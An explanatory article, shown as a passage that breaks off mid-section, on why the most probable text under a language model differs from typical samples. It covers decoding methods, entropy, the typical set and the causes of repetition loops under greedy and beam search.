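# Why the most probable sequence differs from what language models typically sample

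## What are the mode and a typical sample of a language model?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every possible text. Large language models, which are used in chat assistants and coding agents, are neural networks that learn these probabilities from enormous collections of writing. The mode of a language model is the single complete text with the highest probability. A typical sample is the kind of text a program usually produces when it draws texts at random according to the model's probabilities.

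A language model's mode often looks unlike a typical sample from the model, whereas the most common height in a population is also an ordinary height. Searches for the mode have found empty texts or one phrase repeated over and over, which random samples from the same models seldom resemble. This difference affects how engineers generate text, how researchers judge a model, and what tests of a model's behaviour find, since any such test covers only a few of the texts that the model could produce.

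### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model computes probabilities one token at a time, rather than storing a probability for every text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1. In the textbook's toy example, with a vocabulary of four words, the next word after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the"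 with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

The chain rule of probability turns these one-step predictions into the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × p(end | w₁ … wₙ)

The upright bar means "given". The last factor is for the end token, a special token that ends a model's output. Without an end token, as Jurafsky and Martin point out in the 2025 draft of their chapter on simple word-counting models, the probabilities of all two-word texts would add up to 1, and so would those of all three-word texts. Each length would have its own distribution, so we couldn't compare the probability of a short text with that of a long one. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) gives the same factorisation for every string, including the empty one, for which the only factor is the probability that the end token comes first.

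A small model makes the arithmetic visible. Jurafsky and Martin built one from 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley; it looks back only one word. For "I want English food" it gives

0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.000031,

where 0.68 is the probability that the sentence ends after "food". The 0.0011 is for "English" after "want", and it accounts for most of the smallness. Every factor is below 1, so a text can only lose probability as it grows. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of neural machine translation, note that the loss is strict, because softmax never yields a probability of exactly 1.

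### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Multiplying hundreds of such factors gives numbers too small for a computer to represent, so programs add their logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of a probability is its surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an event of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one of probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The five factors of the restaurant sentence have surprisals of about 2, 1.6, 9.8, 1 and 0.6 bits, which add up to 15. The mode is the text with the lowest total surprisal.

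Entropy is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from a distribution:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a horse race taken from a standard information theory textbook. One horse has probability 1/2, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four have 1/64 each. The entropy, or average surprisal, is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight horses had equal chances. The favourite has a surprisal of 1 bit, half the average. In any distribution that is not uniform, the most probable outcome has a lower surprisal than the average. Long texts drawn at random almost always have a surprisal close to the entropy, and this is what makes a sample "typical" in the precise sense.

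Because surprisal grows with length, comparing texts calls for a rate per token. Perplexity is the usual one:

perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. The restaurant sentence has 15 bits over five tokens, counting the end token, an average of about 3, so its perplexity is about 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

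Researchers mostly use perplexity to evaluate models on text that they did not see in training. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Lower is better here because the goal is to predict real text. Perplexity computed on a model's own output measures how predictable that output is to the model, and there is no obvious reason why lower should be better in that case.

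### Drawing a text and searching for the likeliest one

A decoding method is a rule for turning next-token probabilities into text. The simplest in principle is plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling. The program lays the probabilities of all tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point on the line, and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. It then appends that token to the context, has the model compute new probabilities, and repeats until it draws the end token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares each step to throwing a dart at a segment cut into unequal pieces.

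The method chooses one token at a time, but it generates each whole text with the probability the model assigns to it. The chance of generating a text is the product of the chances of choosing each token given the ones before it, which by the chain rule equals the model's probability for the text.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, so the same prompt always leads to the same output. Although sampling each token correctly yields a correct sample of the whole sequence, taking the most probable token each time does not necessarily yield the most probable sequence. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and, as Aboulalaâ stresses, maximising every factor in turn does not in general maximise the product.

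A tree with twelve possible texts is enough to see this. Every text has two tokens and then ends.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | any one of ten tokens (0.1 each) | 0.06 each, 0.60 together |
| B (0.4) | C (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | D (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A as the first token because A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Each of the ten possible next tokens then has probability 0.1, so it ends with a text of probability 0.06 (which of the ten depends on how the program breaks ties). The mode is BC, which is six times as probable at 0.36, but greedy decoding can't reach it after picking A.

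Plain sampling starts with A in 60% of draws and produces BC in 36% and BD in 4%. The most probable text is BC, although the model usually begins with A, because the 60% is split evenly among ten texts while BC alone holds almost all the probability of starting with B. BC has a surprisal of 1.5 bits and each text that begins with A has 4.1, against an entropy of 3.2 bits for the whole tree. This example gives the mode an unusually large share, since a real text runs to hundreds of tokens and no single text has a probability anywhere near 36%.

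If there are only twelve possible texts, we can find the mode by listing them all. But Stahlberg and Byrne point out that with a common vocabulary size of 32,000, the possible translations of up to 20 words outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode, therefore needs more efficient methods than listing every text, and it is slow even with them. People usually approximate it with beam search.

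1. Start from the empty beginning and choose a beam width n, the number of candidates to keep.
2. Extend every unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the candidate's score. Candidates that already end in the end token stay as they are.
3. Keep the n candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the best candidate ends in the end token, and output it.

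A beam of one is greedy decoding. In the tree, a beam of two keeps both A (0.6) and B (0.4) after the first step. The second step gives twelve candidates, of which the best is BC at 0.36, so the beam finds the mode. Width two is just enough here, and it is easy to build a tree where it fails. Suppose there are three first tokens, with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The third is again followed by one token with probability 0.9, while the other two each spread their probability over ten continuations. The mode then has probability 0.29 and begins with the third token, which a beam of two drops after the first step. Stahlberg and Byrne call such a miss a search error. Translation systems have mostly used widths between 5 and 10, often dividing the score by the length of the text. With that correction, the search no longer strictly targets the mode.

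### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Most systems in use neither sample plainly nor search for the mode. They sample, but alter the next-token probabilities before each draw. Temperature divides every logit z by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to 1. At T = 1 the distribution doesn't change. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution towards equal probabilities for all tokens. At any temperature above 0, every token still has some chance of being sampled.

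Truncation does remove tokens. It keeps a set K of them and shares out the whole probability among its members:

q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in K} p(u) if v is in K, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

In top-k sampling, K holds the k most probable tokens. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that this is plain sampling when k equals the size of the vocabulary and greedy decoding when k = 1. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, K is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens in K varies from step to step. In Aboulalaâ's example, one or two tokens may carry nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", whereas many are reasonable after "The story begins with". A fixed k would admit poor candidates in the first case and exclude good ones in the second.

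The four-word example above shows how each rule changes one distribution. The temperature rows are from the large language models chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's January 2026 draft, and the truncation rows follow from the formula.

| Rule | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered (T = 1) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
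| T = 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

Top-p keeps three words here because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.77. The zeros at T = 0.1 are rounded, while those in the last two rows are exact. Systems often combine the rules, conventionally applying temperature before truncation. All of the rules act on one token at a time, and their effect on whole texts is harder to determine than their effect on the single-word probabilities in the table.

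### Why a bad mode is puzzling

At each position in a real text, the training procedure measures the surprisal of the token that came next, and adjusts the network to lower the average. Aboulalaâ shows that this is exactly maximum-likelihood estimation, which looks for the distribution, among those the network can represent, that makes the training texts most probable. It seems that a model that has learned to give good writing a high probability should give the best writing the highest probability, which would make the best writing its mode.

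*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human text with text generated by GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model from the same year, by measuring the perplexity of both under that model. Given the openings of web documents, the model generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. The human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Plain sampling had a higher perplexity, 22.7, and its output tended to drift into incoherence. Greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.50 and beam search with a beam width of 16 had 1.48, so their output was far more probable per token than the human text, but it was bland and often repeated itself in a loop.

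The difference in probability is larger than the perplexities suggest because it compounds with every token. At those average rates, a 200-token passage from greedy decoding is about 10¹⁸³ times as probable under the model as a human passage of the same length. The model gave the repetitive greedy text this much more probability even though it was trained only to make human writing probable.

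## Why is the most probable sequence so rarely sampled?

Plain sampling hardly ever produces a greedy passage, even when that passage is 10¹⁸³ times as probable as a human one. Each ordinary passage is far less probable, but there are so many of them that together they have almost all of the probability. A biased coin shows the same effect and is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### Tosses of a biased coin

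Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and is tossed 16 times. The tosses are independent, so the probability of a particular sequence is the product of 3/4 for every head and 1/4 for every tail. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 1.0%. A particular sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails has a probability of 0.012%, 81 times smaller. But 1,820 sequences have 12 heads, and their combined probability is 22.5%.

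| Heads | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 16 | 0.33% | 5.3% |
| 14 | 120 | 0.11% | 13.4% |
| 13 | 560 | 0.037% | 20.8% |
| 12 | 1,820 | 0.012% | 22.5% |
| 11 | 4,368 | 0.0041% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 8,008 | 0.0014% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00015% | 2.0% |

Replacing a head with a tail always divides the probability of a sequence by 3, but it also changes how many sequences there are. The first tail multiplies the number of sequences by 16, the second by 7.5, the third by 4.7, the fourth by 3.25 and the fifth by 2.4. The total probability of all sequences with a given number of tails grows as long as this multiplier is above 3, which is true up to the fourth tail. The total therefore peaks at 12 heads, although the probability of a single sequence peaks at 16.

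With 16 tosses, all heads comes up about once in a hundred tries. With 100 tosses, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so a computer simulating a million runs of 100 tosses every second would take 36 days on average to produce it once. All heads is still the most likely sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but there are 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads.

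Each head adds 0.415 bits of surprisal and each tail adds 2 bits, so a run of all heads averages 0.415 bits per toss at any length. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits per toss, and random runs scatter around that value. Their standard deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, from 0.17 bits per toss at 16 tosses to 0.07 at 100 and 0.02 at 1,000. A run of all heads is therefore 2.3 standard deviations below the entropy at 16 tosses, 5.8 at 100 and 18 at 1,000.

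MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random strings in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook. Each string has 100 symbols, and each symbol is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the entropy of the whole string is 46.9 bits. The fifteen strings have surprisals between 37.3 and 65.9 bits, while the most probable string, 100 zeros, has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits.

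### The typical set

For sequences of n independent symbols from one distribution with entropy H, the typical set contains every sequence x whose surprisal per symbol is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

| −(1/n) log₂ P(x) − H | ≤ ε

The typical set contains the sequences of n symbols whose probability P(x) lies between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)), where H is the entropy per symbol. By the asymptotic equipartition property, a random sequence falls in this set with probability approaching 1 as n grows, however small ε is. This holds because the surprisal of a sequence is the sum of its symbols' surprisals, and by the law of large numbers the average of many independent surprisals approaches their mean, which is by definition the entropy.

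With ε = 0.1, the typical set for 100 tosses of the coin consists of the sequences with 69 to 81 heads. These sequences hold about 87% of the probability but make up only about one in 11,000 of all possible sequences. For 1,000 tosses, the set runs from 687 to 813 heads and holds more than 99.99% of the probability. In general, the typical set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members, because each has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)) and the total can't exceed 1. If the symbols aren't all equally likely and ε is small enough, the set's share of all possible sequences shrinks toward zero as n grows.

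The surprisal of all heads is 0.396 bits per toss below the entropy, so for any ε smaller than that, all heads is outside the typical set at every length. Its exclusion is partly a matter of definition, since the smallest set with 99% of the probability would include it. Including it would make no practical difference. Stanford Data Compression Class' *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* gives the general theorem that any set exponentially smaller than the typical set has a negligible share of the probability for large n. Even the sequences close to all heads together add little probability. About 19 trillion sequences of 100 tosses have at least 90 heads, and each is more probable than any sequence in the typical set, but a random run produces one of them only about once in 7,300 tries.

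Typical sequences can have very different probabilities, and MacKay warns against taking the name "equipartition" to mean that they are about equally probable. Their surprisals per symbol are close, but the small differences add up over the length of a sequence. For 100 tosses at ε = 0.1, a sequence with 81 heads and one with 69 are both typical, but the first is 3¹², or about 530,000, times as probable as the second.

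The size of the gap depends on the distribution. For a fair coin, all sequences of a given length are equally probable, so they all tie for the mode and are all typical.

The theorem also holds for many sources whose symbols depend on one another, if the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics don't change with position. It is ergodic if you can learn its statistics from a single long output, which rules out a source that starts in one of several regimes with different statistics and never leaves it.

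### The shell of a Gaussian

Continuous quantities can behave in the same way. One example is a spherical Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. In one dimension, most of the probability is near the peak at zero. In 100 dimensions, the peak is still at zero, and the density there is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a distance of 10. Yet more than 99% of points sampled from this distribution are between 8 and 12 from the centre, and only about 0.2% are closer than 8.

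The reason is that volume grows with distance from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to r⁹⁹ × e^(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √99, or about 9.95. Moving outwards lowers the density at each point but increases the shell's volume, just as replacing heads with tails made each sequence less probable and the sequences more numerous. In one dimension the volume doesn't grow, which may be why everyday intuition about bell curves fails here.

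Neural networks that model images show the effect on real data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data, partly because house numbers have less texture and are easier to predict. But these networks don't produce house numbers when sampled.

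### From coins to language models

Tokens are far from independent. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to estimate how uncertain the next character is given the preceding text. In many of their sources, this uncertainty kept falling until the context reached at least about 10,000 characters, so even distant parts of a text help predict what comes next.

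The most probable sequence can differ from typical samples even when each token depends on the one before it. Suppose a toy language model has two tokens, and it repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. Its most probable output of any length is one token repeated throughout, which has a surprisal of 0.15 bits per token. A typical long output switches about once in ten tokens, and its surprisal is close to the model's entropy of 0.47 bits per token. The arithmetic is the same as for MacKay's strings, with a switch in place of a 1.

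However, unlike a real language model, this toy model has the same entropy at every step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) points out that language model generation is neither stationary nor ergodic, so the standard theorem doesn't apply. The paper also reports that models often become more predictable as an output goes on.

In 2024 Raghu Mudumbai's group at the University of Iowa proved a version that needs neither condition. For a text of N tokens, let pₙ be the distribution from which the program drew token yₙ, given all the tokens before it. The theorem compares two averages over the same text:

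L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pₙ(yₙ)

h = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

L is the surprisal per token, which is also the logarithm of the perplexity. The quantity h is the average entropy of the next-token distributions that the model computed at each step. The theorem is that for any margin ε, the probability that L and h differ by more than ε approaches 0 as N grows.

At each step, the surprisal of the drawn token can be above or below the entropy of its distribution, but its expected value equals that entropy, whatever the earlier tokens were. The differences between surprisal and entropy are therefore uncorrelated across steps, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it would be if they were independent. A finite vocabulary limits the variance at each step, so the variance of the average difference over N tokens falls at least as fast as 1/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance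 to limit the chance of a large deviation, then completes the proof.

The result therefore holds for almost any model, provided that the tokens are drawn at random and both averages use the probabilities from which they were drawn. With top-p sampling, for example, both averages must use the truncated probabilities. The theorem does not cover text produced by greedy decoding or text the model did not generate.

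The Iowa group tested the prediction on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. The longest texts had 10,240 tokens. In the plotted runs, surprisal per token stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. *Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties to Generative AI* (Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll, 2026) extended the tests to 583 texts, some longer than 15,000 tokens, from Llama models and Google's Gemma models. For every model, the final differences between surprisal per token and average entropy clustered tightly around zero. Yang and colleagues separately tested the theorem on Llama-3-8B-Instruct outputs for several kinds of task and also found that the difference vanished as the outputs got longer.

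The theorem left little doubt about the direction of these results, but it concerns only the limit of ever longer texts. The experiments show that the two averages also come together at the lengths models actually produce.

For GPT-2 Large, the perplexities reported by Holtzman and colleagues amount to 4.5 bits per token for plain samples and 0.6 bits for greedy text. At those average rates, a greedy passage of 200 tokens is about 10²³⁶ times as probable as a sampled one. Sampling still produces the less probable kind because there are more than 10²³⁶ passages of that kind.

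### A typical set that moves with the text

The Iowa theorem is weaker than the classical one because h depends on the text, whereas H in the coin example is the same for every sequence. The theorem ensures that each long sample has about the surprisal expected along its own path, but two samples can have quite different paths and therefore different expected surprisals.

The Iowa theorem does not by itself establish that samples avoid the mode, as a simple model shows. The model's first token determines, with equal probability, whether the rest of the output is random digits, at 3.3 bits per token, or one fixed passage produced with certainty, at 0 bits per token. The average entropy over all outputs is about 1.7 bits per token, but no single output is close to that average. The theorem still holds because surprisal and entropy agree along each path. Yet the mode is the fixed passage, which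 appears in half of all samples.

Repetitive text can also satisfy the theorem. When a text repeats itself and the next token becomes almost certain, entropy and surprisal fall together, so their averages stay close. Some of the Iowa group's very long texts were ungrammatical or repetitive and still agreed with the theorem.

Samples fall in a fixed shell, as they do for the coin and the Gaussian, only if h also varies little from sample to sample. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the path-dependent sum, which they call the realised entropy, from its average over all samples, which is the ordinary entropy of the whole output. They rely on measurements by Yang and colleagues for the further claim that a long sample's surprisal is close to this fixed entropy, and they treat that claim as an approximation.

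Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, state a stronger result. Under assumptions about how tokens depend on one another and how uncertain each next token is, the probability that a sample falls outside the fixed shell decreases exponentially with the sample's length. They use this to motivate a search method that splices together pieces of separate samples, since a spliced text can fall outside the shell. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which have to exclude models like the one that recites or writes digits.

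Some evidence suggests that ordinary text behaves this way. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) represents texts as random trees and derives an equipartition property for the trees. In real texts, the entropy rates estimated with language models fluctuate less as the texts get longer. A fixed shell is therefore a reasonable picture of long texts of one kind, but probably a poor one of a model's outputs across all prompts and genres.

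Which text is typical also depends on the model. The Iowa group used Llama 3.1 8B to score a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, and the surprisal of both was several standard deviations above the average entropy. Good writing can evidently be too surprising to be typical for a model. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll made 444 comparisons in which one model scored another's output and found similar mismatches even between the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. They caution that differences in decoding settings and in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may account for part of this.

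### Short answers, groups of answers and good modes

The mode is rare only if the output as a whole has high entropy. The mode has the smallest surprisal of any output, and the smallest surprisal can't exceed the average, so the mode's probability is at least 2^(−H), where H is now the entropy of the whole output in bits. If an answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the mode makes up at least half of the samples, and at 0.1 bits it makes up at least 93%. One-word answers to easy factual questions, such as the capital of France, usually have low entropy, so people usually see the mode.

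Yang and colleagues express entropy per token as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. In some models trained to follow instructions, they found factors as low as 1.2 near the start of an output. If the factor stayed at 1.2, the most probable sequence of ten tokens would have a probability of at least 16%. For 1,000 tokens, that lower bound falls to about 10⁻⁷⁹, which is too small to be useful. Translated sentences fall between these lengths, and researchers have directly measured how rarely sampled translations match the most probable one.

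The typical set defined above contains sequences of one length, while a language model's mode is the most probable text of any length, which favors short texts.

Whether the most probable outcome is rarely sampled also depends on what counts as one outcome. If we record only the number of heads in 16 tosses, the most probable result is 12, which is also a typical result. The mode differs from a typical sample only when we keep track of the order. Similarly, if we group the texts of the twelve-text tree by their first token, the most probable group is also the one that sampling usually gives. People who read a model's answers often care about the meaning and ignore the wording, so they group many texts together without noticing. The most probable meaning may then be common in samples even though the most probable wording is not. No neutral grouping settles which of the two is "the" most probable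 answer.

Formal typicality also does not depend on how a sequence looks. Twelve heads in a row followed by four tails has the same surprisal as any jumbled sequence of 12 heads and four tails, so it is just as typical. Likewise, a text that alternates between dull repetition and gibberish could have an ordinary average surprisal.

Finally, an output can be both atypical and excellent. Suppose a model imitates a fallible typist who gets each word right with probability 0.99 and otherwise makes one of many possible typos. The most probable version of a 1,000-word text is the one without typos, which most readers would prefer, but it appears in only about 0.004% of samples. A typical sample has around ten errors.

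Something similar happens with books that a model has memorised. In the Iowa tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* had a surprisal several standard deviations below the average entropy, which was only 0.11 bits per token. The model gave each correct next token a probability of about 99% on average, but random sampling would still probably depart from the book after about 100 tokens. The excerpt is too probable to be typical, but it isn't bad writing.

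Rarity can't be the problem with greedy and beam search output, because the counting argument applies equally to a flawless copy and to an endless loop. Which of these a model's most probable text resembles depends on the next-token probabilities it has learned. A method that aims for typical surprisal, such as locally typical sampling, therefore needs a further assumption about what readers like.

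## Why do greedy and beam search make models repeat themselves?

In the late 2010s, neural networks used to continue stories or articles often repeated the same phrase until they reached the length limit when run with greedy decoding or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues measured how often this happened with GPT-2 Large. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, two tokens or longer, at least three times in a row.

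| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |

Almost three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop, about 260 times the rate in human text. Plain samples from the same network looped slightly less often than human text, so the network's probabilities alone don't explain the high rate in greedy passages. The loops appear when a program keeps choosing the most probable continuation. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling to cut off the unlikely tokens that make plain samples incoherent, and its output came close to human text on both measures.

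Perplexity doesn't fully account for the differences in repetition. Beam search found slightly more probable text per token than greedy decoding, but looped less than half as often. Repetition is also a smaller problem in translation and summarisation, where the input leaves less freedom about what to write.

### Each repeat makes the next one more probable

Holtzman and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on texts that repeated a phrase many times, and found that the phrase's probability rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even with phrases made of random tokens.

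Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter network trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They fed the network 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated 100 times in a row, and compared the probability of every token with its probability in the first copy.

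In the second copy, over 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than in the first. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The probabilities for real sentences started higher, rose faster and reached higher levels than those for the random strings.

This last finding helps explain why greedy decoding is prone to loops. It produces sentences that are highly probable under the model, and these have the strongest feedback. For example, one of the team's greedy outputs about a lunar crater repeated that the crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands until the text ended.

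Random sampling can also break a loop that greedy decoding would continue. Suppose the model has just written a ten-token sentence, and each token needed to repeat it has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding is certain to repeat the sentence, and would be even if each probability were only 0.4, provided that no other token had a higher one. Plain sampling repeats it once with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and five times in a row with probability 0.5%. But if the feedback pushes the probabilities up to 0.99, plain sampling repeats the sentence five times in a row 61% of the time, so strong feedback can trap a sampler for a while too.

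Loops can also arise without any feedback. In a model that looks back only one word, each word has a single most probable successor, so once greedy decoding reaches a word a second time, everything after it repeats. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a similar 2021 analysis by Fu and colleagues, which attributes loops to words that many other words tend to lead to. Xu and colleagues object that modern networks use much more context than one word. In a one-word model, the tenth repetition is also no more probable than the first, whereas the experiments found that it was more probable.

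### Copying circuits

Researchers understand fairly well how this feedback arises inside the network. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, uses units called attention heads to draw on earlier tokens. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After "I love oranges. I love", an induction head would raise the probability of "oranges". This copying is useful because it lets a model reuse a name from earlier in a document, or follow the pattern of a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

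*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such loops as in-context learning out of control. Induction heads come to dominate the next-token scores and suppress the contributions of other heads. Neurons called repetition neurons then amplify the copying signal. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites causal evidence for the role of these neurons from an experiment in which researchers switched off a small set of them and substantially reduced repetition. The paper itself examines the side effects of such interventions, since a model that copies less may also learn less from the examples in its prompt.

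Copying heads probably explain only part of the repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares loops that follow ordinary prose with loops induced by a repetitive prompt, and concludes that different mechanisms sustain them. It also finds that attention heads contribute differently to the first few repetitions and to later ones. According to the survey, prompted repetition relies on a specialised circuit that develops late in training, whereas repetition after ordinary prose appears very early and does not need that circuit. In the latter case, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the network repeats itself by default.

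### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They measured repetition mainly by the share of two-word sequences in a passage that repeat an earlier one. They sorted each of five text collections by this measure, cut it into six parts of equal word count, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and their output was over ten times as repetitive as their training text.

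Sorting texts in this way may also sort them by subject or style, so the correlation could have other causes. In a second experiment, the team kept the full collections but often hid repeated word sequences from the network's attention during training, so it had to predict the next word without them. On Wikitext-103, this reduced repetition in greedy output from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human text. Hiding an equal number of random words reduced it only to 38%. Since the method didn't change the training objective, the result is evidence that maximum-likelihood training alone isn't to blame.

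However, the network became worse at predicting real text, with its perplexity rising from 22.0 to 28.3. Repetition is a normal part of good writing, and a model that can't learn from it loses useful information. When Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of words from an ordinary GPT-2 model, the probabilities of words tied to a text's subject fell noticeably, while those of grammatical words hardly changed. The model had evidently learned that a subject mentioned once is likely to come up again.

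This experiment can't separate the effects of the training text and copying circuits, because hiding repeated words also removes the examples from which a copying circuit would develop. The two explanations are compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* cites a 2026 result by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text governs whether induction heads form. It also notes that the causal experiments each cover only a few models, which the researchers trained themselves, so it is less clear how well the results apply to models trained by others.

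A model can learn from human writing to repeat whole sentences, even though only about 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 immediately repeat the one before. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, the text is no longer ordinary prose. It may be a song, a list or a faulty web page, and such texts tend to keep repeating.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one text in a thousand repeats a line forever, and in all other texts each line repeats the one before with probability 0.1. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would make the following predictions.

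| Repeats so far | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

Each repeat is evidence that the text is one of the rare ones that repeat endlessly, so the probability of another repeat rises and then levels off. Xu and colleagues measured a similar pattern, but this imaginary model makes no errors. Self-reinforcement alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned badly.

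By 2023, loops had become rare in chat assistants. Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's OPT family fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Repetition also depended on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on instructions and answers with little repetition reduced its repetition rate from 48% to 15%, while fine-tuning it on instruction data made from Wikipedia articles raised the rate to 54%.

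### Loops in reasoning models

The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

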